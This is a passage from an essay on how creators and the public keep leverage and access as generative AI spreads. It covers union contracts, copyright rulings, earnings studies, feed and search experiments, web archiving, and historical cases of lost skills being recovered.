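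The actors followed in June. More than 90 per cent of those who voted approved the deal, but only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The union had been expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. A production that used a synthetic performer, meaning one that AI had invented, would have had to pay what a human actor would have earned into a fund, as in the bargaining example. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the tax was a non-starter (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

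The studios agreed instead not to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value". They must first notify the union and bargain, and if they break the rules, an arbitrator can award more than a human actor's pay. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but a producer must show that the synthetic performer adds it compared with both a human and a digital replica. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter studios. He may be right, but a studio making a long series entirely with AI could absorb a month's delay more easily than a tax on every role.

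SAG-AFTRA had more success with advertisers. The union says its 2025 commercials contract includes terms to "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers".

Another new clause protects the actors' ability to strike. Producers can't use a performer's digital replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Without this clause, a studio might have used an actor's replica to keep filming while she was on strike. The clause covers copies of real performers, so any limits on using synthetic performers during a strike would have to come from the rules on synthetic performers.

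Directors also accepted a four-year contract in June, instead of the usual three-year one, during what *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (Ray, 2026) calls a historic slump. The studios proposed the longer term to the actors for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

A long contract has advantages for creators too, because it preserves terms they won when AI was a worse substitute for their work. Studios can't demand new terms every time AI improves. But the writers' contract expires on 1 May 2030 and the actors' on 30 June 2030, and both groups will then have to bargain with studios that can use whatever AI is available by that time.

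### Whether copyright lets creators refuse

Most authors, illustrators and journalists have no union contract with an AI company. Any leverage they have over one usually comes from copyright. American courts disagree about how much leverage that is, because they disagree about fair use, which allows people to copy protected works without permission in some circumstances. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original.

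In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic could lawfully train its chatbot Claude on books, but could not keep a library of millions of pirated ones. Lee (2025), in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win*, said the decision would be a blueprint for AI companies if higher courts upheld it. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). If he is right, an author who sells a book to the public can't keep it out of training, because a company only needs to buy one copy.

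Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026 (Associated Press, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026). At trial, the company had faced damages of up to $150,000 for each work it had wilfully infringed (Hamit, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement*, 2026). The theoretical maximum for all the books in the settlement was over $72 billion. The threat of these damages gave authors real leverage, but only because Anthropic had pirated the books, and they would not have it against a company that bought its copies.

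Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for an AI company, Meta, that June. But he warned that AI output could flood the market for human work, and that authors with better evidence of this might defeat a fair use defence, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool with material from Westlaw, a legal research service, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, declined to license the material. ROSS then trained its tool on memos that another company had based on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this was not fair use, partly because it harmed a potential market for licensing the summaries to train AI.

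Judges disagree about whether that licensing market should count. As Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains, Chhabria considered the argument circular, because an owner loses a licence fee only if the law requires a licence, which is what the court has to decide. The appeals court, which had already found ROSS's use minimally transformative at best, didn't address this objection. It also distinguished ROSS's search tool, which couldn't write anything new, from generative AI. A novelist can therefore take some encouragement from the ruling but can't yet rely on it. The main cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending.

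An adviser to the EU's highest court, Maciej Szpunar, has recommended a different arrangement, in which companies may generally train on published works unless the owners opt out, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. Under this arrangement, a chatbot's answers can still infringe a publisher's rights, for example by reusing an article's wording so recognisably that users no longer need to read the original. Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the court, which will rule in the coming months.

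The right to opt out gives publishers something to withhold, but they may lose too much by using it. The European Publishers Council said that publishers depend on Google for readers and shouldn't have to choose between appearing in searches and protecting their rights (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). If a newspaper did have to choose and opted out, it could lose much of its audience, while Google would lose one source among thousands, so the newspaper is in much the same position as a writer who bargains alone.

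Owners of large collections have more leverage. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay *The New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year for its journalism. Universal Music settled its case against the AI music company Udio that October and licensed its recordings for a new service, and Warner Music made a similar deal with Suno a month later. How much of this money reaches journalists and musicians depends on their contracts. Each training licence may also weaken the owner's position in later negotiations by improving a model that can substitute for the licensed works. When a licence expires, the AI company doesn't necessarily have to discard a model that has already learned from them.

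### What has happened to creators' earnings

Freelancers are likely to feel competition from AI early, because clients can stop hiring them without breaking a contract. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in the most affected writing jobs got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less than freelancers in less affected occupations. Visual work showed similar effects after the release of image generators. A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best may have lost more.

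Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied job advertisements on another large platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 per cent relative to those for jobs that were harder to automate. Advertisements for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent after image generators became available. Both studies concern early systems, so they probably understate how much work current ones can replace. They also can't show whether writers who lost work on these platforms found it elsewhere.

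Surveys cover more kinds of creator but are less reliable, because people who have lost work have more reason to reply. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, about a quarter of illustrators and more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey, 39 per cent of British novelists said generative AI had reduced their income.

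The most widely quoted figures for music and film as a whole are projections. CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, commissioned a forecast that puts 24 per cent of music creators' revenue and 21 per cent of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk in 2028 (*Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI*, 2024). eWeek reports that translators who adapt works for dubbing and subtitles could lose 56 per cent of their revenue, and screenwriters and directors 15 to 20 per cent. *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026), from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, gives the same 24 and 21 per cent, so its figures are probably not an independent estimate.

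These percentages describe a loss compared with a world without generative AI, not a fall from today's income. CISAC equates the 24 per cent in music with €4 billion a year, which implies that musicians would earn almost €13 billion in 2028 instead of nearly €17 billion. The forecasters based their assumptions on interviews and market projections, according to the summary of the *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), and CISAC represents people with a stake in the result. Royalties have kept growing. CISAC's member societies collected a record €13.97 billion across all the arts in 2024, according to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025), though translators or illustrators could have suffered large losses even as the total rose.

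### Who benefits from a preference for human work

Many people value human work more when they know a human made it. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) ran six experiments with nearly 3,000 people, who rated the same pictures lower when a label attributed them to AI. But people often can't tell without a label. In Porter and Machery's (2024) experiment, readers did slightly worse than chance at distinguishing AI poems from those of famous poets, and they liked the AI poems more. A preference for human work therefore gives creators little leverage unless audiences can find out whether a human made a work.

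Concert audiences can usually see who is performing. Royalties from live performance and background music in venues grew by 9.6 per cent to €3.5 billion, according to GEMA, even as AI music spread. But the economist Alan Krueger calculated in *Rockonomics* (2019) that the top 1 per cent of performers took 60 per cent of concert revenue in 2017, up from 26 per cent in 1982.

A premium for human work can give leverage to many creators or only a few, depending on what the audience is paying for. Fans of Taylor Swift want to hear Taylor Swift, so nobody can replace her if she refuses to perform. If the audience at a hotel bar wants a human pianist, the hotel has to hire a human, but it can hire any competent one. This preference gives pianists leverage as a group, and they can use it only by refusing together. Without a union, they may keep their jobs but have no say over what they play.

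Creators can also earn more by using AI. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong found that after ChatGPT's release, web developers on a freelance platform gained work while translators lost it. They argue that AI at first makes workers in an occupation more productive, but starts to replace them once it passes an inflection point. If they are right, an illustrator who earns more this year because she works faster with AI can't assume she will have more leverage next year. Her rivals can use the same tools, and her clients may learn to use them without her.

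### Paying creators and preserving their power to refuse

Collective licensing lets a collecting society negotiate for thousands of creators who would achieve little alone. In September 2025, the Swedish music society STIM introduced a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs in return for payment. Such a licence gives creators leverage if the society can turn down a bad offer on behalf of most of its members. If the law compels the society to license everything at a set fee, its members get money but lose the power to refuse.

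In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo proposes a "human creator viability" rule that would require AI systems in creative fields to leave human creators able to earn a living, and companies to share licensing revenue with them through a mandatory scheme. He doesn't specify how many creators must be able to earn a living, or how good a living it should be. Even a generous scheme would mainly compensate people for being replaced. Another of his proposals would provide more leverage by giving cultural communities the right to exclude their materials from AI training or set conditions on their use. But somebody would have to decide who may refuse on a community's behalf, and a community could use this right against its own dissenters.

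Governments can also fund human creative work through taxes. France takes about a tenth of the price of every cinema ticket to support film-making, and it could put a similar levy on AI services. Ireland began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week in 2022, and they spent more time on their art than comparable artists who didn't receive the money. Such payments help to sustain independent creative work, even if they give artists no leverage over AI companies.

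Artists who live on public grants depend on the state instead of the market. This would matter less if states continued to depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have historically given people schooling and political rights partly because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. A government that got most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and it could cut an artist's grant without losing any revenue. It would also have a financial reason not to offend the companies, which might make it reluctant to fund plays that attack them.

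This outcome isn't inevitable. Norway gets much of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy, although it had democratic institutions long before it found the oil. Governments could reduce the risk by dividing the money among many independent funds, so that no single minister or company could cut it off. Union members could also keep some power by paying into strike funds while studios still need their work.

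## Access to channels that AI does not filter

A songwriter who can refuse a bad contract still needs a way to reach listeners, and people tired of bland songs need a way to find hers. If she and they both depend on one company's recommender, the company can make her songs hard to find without cutting her pay or breaking any agreement.

It would be easy to conclude that people need unfiltered channels, but there are none. Editors choose what goes on the front page, librarians decide which books to buy, and friends mention some films and not others. A reader without any such help would face millions of books in no particular order. It is more useful to ask whether a channel has four properties that people can test:

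- Users can see how it orders things, and can change the order.
- They can reach the original work.
- They can tell who made it.
- They can turn to other selectors that don't share the same fault.

| Channel | See and change the order | Reach the original | Tell who made it | Turn to independent selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed newspaper | See it, but not change it | Its own articles, but rarely the documents behind them | Usually, from the byline | Yes, if there are rival papers |
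| Chronological feed | Yes, newest first from accounts the user picked | Yes for posts, by link for the rest | An account name, which may be false | Partly, since one company runs the feed |
| Chatbot's summary | No | By link, if there is one | Often unclear, because it blends sources | Hardly, since chatbots share mistakes |
| Public library | Yes, through the catalogue | Yes | Nearly always | Yes, other libraries and librarians |

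Newspaper readers can't rearrange the front page, and in a town with one paper they have no other editor to turn to. But they all see the same front page, so they can complain about it together, which is harder to do with a chatbot's private answers.

The summary does badly mainly because of what users can't see. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that Google doesn't publish its criteria for showing an AI Overview, the AI-written answer at the top of many search pages. Users can ask a chatbot what it left out, and may get a good answer, but they first have to suspect that something is missing.

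Libraries are the best of these channels, but some AI-written books reach their users. In 2025 the news site 404 Media found such books on Hoopla, an e-book service that many American libraries offer and whose titles librarians don't pick individually.

A channel can use AI and still do well on these tests. If people could replace a search engine's AI ranking with another company's, or with a simple list by date, they would have more control than a newspaper gives them.

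### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Users can often leave an algorithmic feed for a chronological one with a tap. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this switch in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Their main sample was 4,965 active X users in the United States in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of them used X's default feed, where an algorithm selects and orders posts, and 24 per cent used the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

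This amounted to two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed switched it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. These estimates are imprecise, and the effect on views of Zelensky could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 points.

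Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect. On the same questions, people who left the algorithmic feed differed from those who stayed by about one point at most. This group was three times as large as the other, so the researchers had a better chance of detecting any change.

The likely explanation is the accounts that people followed. Several hundred participants let a browser extension record the first 100 posts they would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. The algorithm also promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows. After the seven weeks, their chronological feeds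 contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, so switching back would not have restored their earlier feed.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever held people's attention, which happened to be conservative content at that time and place.

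Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so it can't show that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, as Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) says they do. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment might react differently from people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for differences such as age and education, but they can't rule out differences in personality. To settle the question, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

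### What the Facebook and Instagram study could not show

The X results change how we should interpret an earlier, larger experiment. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different posts, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Readers could reasonably infer that the algorithms had little political influence.

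But the participants had already been using algorithmic feeds, so the study tested only what happens when people switch an algorithm off. If the algorithm had influenced whom they followed and what they believed, switching it off might well have changed nothing, as on X. So the null result can't be used to show that Facebook's algorithm hadn't influenced anyone, although the result from X, a different platform in a different year, doesn't prove that it had.

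Experiments in which people left Facebook fit this explanation. In one from 2018, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, deactivating people's accounts reduced political polarisation. Leaving cuts people off from both the algorithm and the accounts they followed at its suggestion.

An exit can therefore come too late to restore someone's earlier position, which is a small case of hysteresis. A law that guarantees everyone a chronological feed helps a teenager opening a first account more than someone who has followed an algorithm's suggestions for ten years. A platform could improve the exit by keeping a list of the accounts each user followed on its recommendation and offering to unfollow them all when the user turns the algorithm off.

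### Answers in place of sources

An AI answer at the top of a search page gives people less reason to visit other websites. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured this effect with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension hid Google's AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Participants generally didn't work out what the researchers were testing.

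Overviews came up in about 42 per cent of searches. In those searches, people who could see the overview averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. Other websites therefore lost about ten visits for every hundred searches of all kinds. Agarwal and Sen put the drop in clicks at 39.8 per cent in an article with slightly newer figures. People who saw the overviews didn't find searching any easier or think the results any better.

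People whose overviews vanished visited more sources within the same two weeks, so they still had the habit. This result is more encouraging than that of the X experiment, but all of these people had used ordinary search before, and someone who grows up with AI answers might not have that habit. The researchers also sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many of its members dropped out, and a number installed other extensions to get around it. They evidently preferred a list of links, at least to being forced to use conversational search.

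Google introduced AI Overviews for all American users in May 2024 but didn't start introducing them in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) therefore compares search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5 per cent relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the overviews affected no one else, American visits from search fell by 12 to 14 per cent.

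Commercial publishers report much larger losses. Google sent hundreds of publishers 40 per cent fewer visitors in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to the analytics company Chartbeat (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). The publisher Ziff Davis said its visits from unpaid Google results had fallen by about 37 per cent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Search visits to its technology site CNET were down 54 per cent in October, and those to a rival, Tom's Guide, were down 64 per cent (TheWrap, *AI Shopping Is Booming. For Publishers, Is This an Opportunity or Reckoning?*). Chatbots send few readers in return, accounting for less than 1 per cent of publishers' page views at the end of 2025 (Axios, 2026, *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*).

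These figures don't separate AI from other causes, such as people starting their searches on TikTok or Reddit, and losses are smaller across the web as a whole. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Search isn't dead, it's fragmenting* that Google traffic to the 40,000 largest American websites fell by only 2.5 per cent in 2025. The Daily Mail told her that the effect on its total traffic was small, because more than half its users come to the site directly. Google's answers are probably a much greater danger to a little-known travel blog, which few people visit directly.

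If such a blog closes, readers lose the original as well as the link to it. Publishers can't easily protect themselves by refusing to let Google use their pages. Agarwal and Sen point out that the overview appears above a publisher's link whether or not it draws on that publisher's work.

For news, feeds currently matter far more than chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 48 countries and territories, 54 per cent of people used social media and video networks for news, and 51 per cent used news organisations' own sites and apps. The networks were ahead for the first time, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Only 10 per cent got news from a chatbot each week, up from 7 per cent a year before, and 1 per cent called chatbots their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of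 AI chatbots for news* (2026). Young people use them most. Weekly use for news ranges from 4 per cent in Britain to 14 per cent in South Korea, according to the institute's podcast *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026).

In the survey, 42 per cent of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original story, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Among all respondents, most of whom never use chatbots for news, the figure was only 4 per cent, against 19 per cent for search. People may overstate how often they check. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked what people did on Google and found that only 1 per cent of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source the Overview cited.

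### Holes in the record

Anyone who wants to check whether a newspaper has softened its old reporting, or whether people used to argue differently, needs a copy from the time. The Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive, has been saving copies of web pages since 1996. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, points out that these copies are often the only reliable evidence of how a story first appeared.

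Many publishers now block the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. *The New York Times* began a "hard block" in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab count quoted by Techdirt. Five large chains own many of those sites, so decisions at a few head offices can leave gaps in the historical record of hundreds of towns. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that European publishers are doing the same.

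The publishers' fear has some basis. The Next Web cites a 2023 analysis that found material from the Internet Archive in major AI training datasets. But according to the Internet Archive, which has an interest in saying so, the publishers who spoke to Nieman Lab couldn't name an AI company that had taken their own articles through the Archive.

Even without blocking, the record is incomplete. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center study in which 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 had disappeared ten years later. By its own analysis, the archive has saved only about 15 per cent of the pages that disappear.

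On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised publishers a single instruction that would keep a site's content out of AI training, according to The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*. If publishers trusted the instruction, they would have less reason to block archives. But it won't take full effect until some time in 2027, and it doesn't bind companies that haven't adopted it. Nicholas Thompson, the head of *The Atlantic*, has said he worries about small AI developers as well as large ones, and the small ones may be the least likely to adopt it.

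Reading rooms offer more protection. Since 2013 British law has let the British Library and five other libraries copy British websites, but people can read most of the copies only on the libraries' premises. This preserves the record and makes mass copying difficult, but it also makes the record inconvenient to use. Several archives under different owners would be safer than a single collection. After a cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023, its web archive was offline for more than a year.

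Some people are also collecting text from before generative AI. The programmer John Graham-Cumming keeps a list of such collections called "low-background steel". The name refers to steel that scientists salvage from old ships because it was made before nuclear tests put radioactive particles in the air. An old copy of Wikipedia is similarly useful because a reader can be nearly certain that people wrote it. These collections help people remember alternatives and check claims about the past, but they can't supply anything new and become less relevant to current life every year.

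### Feeds and filters that users control

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some control over the order in which they see content. Since August 2023, the largest platforms and search engines have had to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the use of personal data about a user's behaviour and interests. They must also explain the main factors that determine what people see.

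A company can still control a feed that doesn't use profiling. TikTok, for example, chose to show videos that are popular locally and worldwide to people who turn off personalisation. The company determines the order, and popular videos are little help to someone looking for alternatives to them.

Companies can also make choosing a feed tiresome and hardly worthwhile by requiring people to do it again every time they open an app. In October 2025 a Dutch court ruled in favour of the campaign group Bits of Freedom, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. The court ordered Meta to keep users on the feed they chose.

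Most people never change such settings. The quarter of participants in the X experiment who had switched away from the default feed beforehand were somewhat older and more likely to have been to college than the rest. Making the chronological feed the default would reach many more people than offering it as an option, and anyone who preferred the algorithm could still turn it on.

Users can have more than two choices. On the social network Bluesky, anyone can write a rule for selecting and ordering posts, and others can subscribe to it. One popular feed shows posts from people who rarely post, whose posts engagement-based rankings tend to place low. This does well on the ordering test, and because strangers write the rules, users also have many selectors to choose from. Users still have to find a good rule, and some will follow whichever is most popular.

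Outsiders can even reorder a feed without the platform's cooperation. Gauthier and colleagues mention researchers who used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in X's feed, which changed how people felt about the opposing party. Agarwal and Sen's extension did something similar on Google. People need this kind of independence to be able to revise their culture. But these extensions run in desktop browsers, and most people use social media through phone apps that don't allow them. A company can also break an extension by redesigning its pages. A legal right to use outside ranking tools would therefore do more than the tools alone.

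Deezer took a narrower approach in October 2026, when it gave listeners a setting to filter AI music. Since AI tracks account for so few of its streams, most listeners would probably notice little difference. The setting will matter more if AI music becomes popular, because people who dislike it will already have a way to avoid it.

Provenance labels are meant to show who made a work. The best-known system, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record to a file that shows which camera or program made it and how someone edited it afterwards. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. But people can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and many apps discard it when someone uploads a file. In 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with these credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. A missing label doesn't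 show that a photograph is fake, since most genuine photographs don't have one.

### Whether people would drown without AI filters

This control may seem pointless if AI produces so much that nobody can find anything without AI's help. If Deezer listed new tracks in order of arrival, listeners would have to get past nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day. Volume is a problem for the Internet Archive too, which reports in *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) that waves of automated traffic forced it to install protections that sometimes lock out real readers. In the Facebook and Instagram study, people who switched to chronological feeds also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

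The objection is right that access now depends on some automatic filtering. People have accepted this in email for over twenty years, and spam filters show that they can do so without losing control. A spam filter moves suspicious messages to a folder that users can open. They can rescue a message and train the filter not to repeat the mistake, and they can switch providers if they are dissatisfied. Most feeds have nothing like the spam folder, so a musician's fans can't look through the songs that a recommender left out.

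People also need less filtering when they already know whom they want to hear from. A chronological feed of 200 chosen accounts doesn't get longer when strangers upload more AI videos, and a library's shelf doesn't either. But people who listen only to names they already know won't hear from newcomers who have no followers.

Human selectors could find her. Someone who gave each track one minute could get through 480 in an eight-hour day, so fewer than 200 people could sample 90,000 in a day. A large streaming company could afford to hire that many people, but a local radio station could not, and nobody could afford to hire enough people to sample the billions of pages on the web.

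An AI filter could make the human selectors' job manageable by removing obvious junk first, as long as they could check what it had removed. If people uploaded 80,000 songs they had made themselves in one day, a filter that wrongly removed 1 per cent would hide 800 of them. The musicians would need to find out and be able to ask a person to listen. Services that used the same filter would hide the same songs, so it would help if some radio stations, record shops and libraries kept choosing music by ear.

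## Whether a lost capacity can be rebuilt

If every radio station let the same filter choose its music and regretted it twenty years later, the stations would need people who could pick out promising new songs, but most of the people who used to do this would have retired. The best evidence on whether a society can recover such a skill comes from practical skills that people lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

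### Kayaks in northwest Greenland

When the explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes wintered with the Polar Inuit in 1853 and 1861, they found a people without kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. The Polar Inuit couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, trace the loss of these tools to an epidemic in the 1820s that apparently killed the older people who knew how to make them. The survivors buried the dead with their possessions, as was the custom, so they had nothing left to copy.

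The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but they couldn't work out how to make them. Bows were especially hard to reinvent. The Inuit had little wood except driftwood, so they built short bows, which break easily, and lashed a web of sinew along the back to strengthen them.

Around 1862, a group of Inuit who could make all three arrived from Baffin Island. The Polar Inuit took up the tools immediately, and their shrinking population began to grow. Around 1900, their kayaks were still broad, like those of Baffin Island, but over the next half-century the design returned to the slimmer West Greenland shape.

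The date of the loss is uncertain. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (Walls, Knudsen and Larsen, 2015) reports that archaeologists thought the Polar Inuit had given up kayaks before 1800, which would rule out an epidemic in the 1820s as the cause. After re-dating a kayak found in the region, it concludes that a local tradition lasted until shortly before the colonial period. Whatever the date, the Polar Inuit went without kayaks for decades and then got them back quickly from migrants who already built them. They were lucky that the migrants came, since nobody had planned for it.

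### Too few people to copy

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians then slowly lost their more complicated skills. By the time Europeans arrived, they had about two dozen kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs and fishing nets. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but no bone tools from the last 3,500 years or so.

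Henrich explains this with a model in which each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but they make different mistakes, and occasionally one ends up better than the person they copied. A large group will probably contain somebody this lucky, whom the next generation can copy. In a small group, even the best learner is usually worse than the old expert. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

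−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, N is the number of people learning from one another, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose nets are hard to copy, with α = 8 and β = 1. With 4,000 learners, skill rises by about 0.9 per generation. With 800, Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania, it falls by about 0.7. Skill holds steady at about 1,670 learners. If throwing clubs are easier to copy, with α = 5, skill at making them holds steady at only about 83 learners. So the same 800 people would get better at making clubs while getting worse at making nets.

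A small population also makes a lost skill harder to recover. A gifted Tasmanian might reinvent the net, but with so few people to copy it, the skill would decay again. Henrich thinks this could happen repeatedly without leaving any trace for archaeologists.

Other researchers dispute much of this account. *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read, 2006) argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for the work they did, and that people usually drop a skill because they have changed how they get food or which technology they use. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) contends that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes. Vaesen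 and colleagues also found eight studies that had tested population size alongside other explanations for a culture's complexity. In six of them, population size made no clear difference.

Critics also object that in small societies children learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, had replied to Read that the result holds as long as some people later learn from the best. That is true of his model, but if everyone learns only from a parent or copies the majority, a larger population gives no protection against losing skills.

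The critics seem to have the stronger argument about Tasmania. But the model is still a reasonable warning about skills that people do learn by copying experts, such as playing the violin. Vaesen and colleagues add that a small group can make up for a shortage of talent by practising more.

### Hebrew and Māori

Spolsky (2013), in *What can endangered language activists learn from the “revival” of Hebrew?*, says Hebrew was never dead, though it is the usual example of a dead language that people revived. Jews had gone on praying and writing in it for nearly two thousand years. They had stopped using it for everyday conversation and speaking it to babies, and these were the uses that needed restoring.

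Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who moved to Palestine in 1881, spoke only Hebrew to his family. According to the Academy of the Hebrew Language's *Eliezer Ben-Yehuda*, he also founded newspapers that spread new words, helped bring Hebrew into schools, and started a language council and a seventeen-volume dictionary. But one family couldn't have changed what a whole community spoke. Jewish immigrants spoke Yiddish, Russian, Ladino and other languages, and needed one in common. Their children learned Hebrew at school, used it outside class and later spoke it to their own children. The shift took two or three decades. Spolsky adds that the community was ideologically committed and kept itself apart, conditions few other groups reviving a language could reproduce.

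In another paper, Spolsky compares Hebrew with Māori. By the 1970s, few children in New Zealand were learning Māori as their first language, although many of their grandparents spoke it. In 1982, Māori families began setting up *kōhanga reo*, or "language nests", where older speakers looked after small children and spoke to them in Māori. The government made the language official in 1987. In the 2023 census, about 214,000 people, or 4.3 per cent of the population, said they could hold an everyday conversation in Māori.

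This is an achievement, but most Māori still don't speak the language. The movement had living speakers, schools and a law supporting it, which is more than Ben-Yehuda started with. Unlike the immigrants, though, Māori had no practical need for a common language, because nearly everybody in New Zealand already speaks English.

### Instructions for an atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied nuclear weapons design, a skill that many people would like the world to lose. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and send to a stranger, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Riding a bicycle depends on tacit knowledge, so parents teach it by helping a child practice rather than by giving written instructions. Physics Today's *Learning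 to build the bomb* applies the same distinction to where new nuclear states get their workforce.

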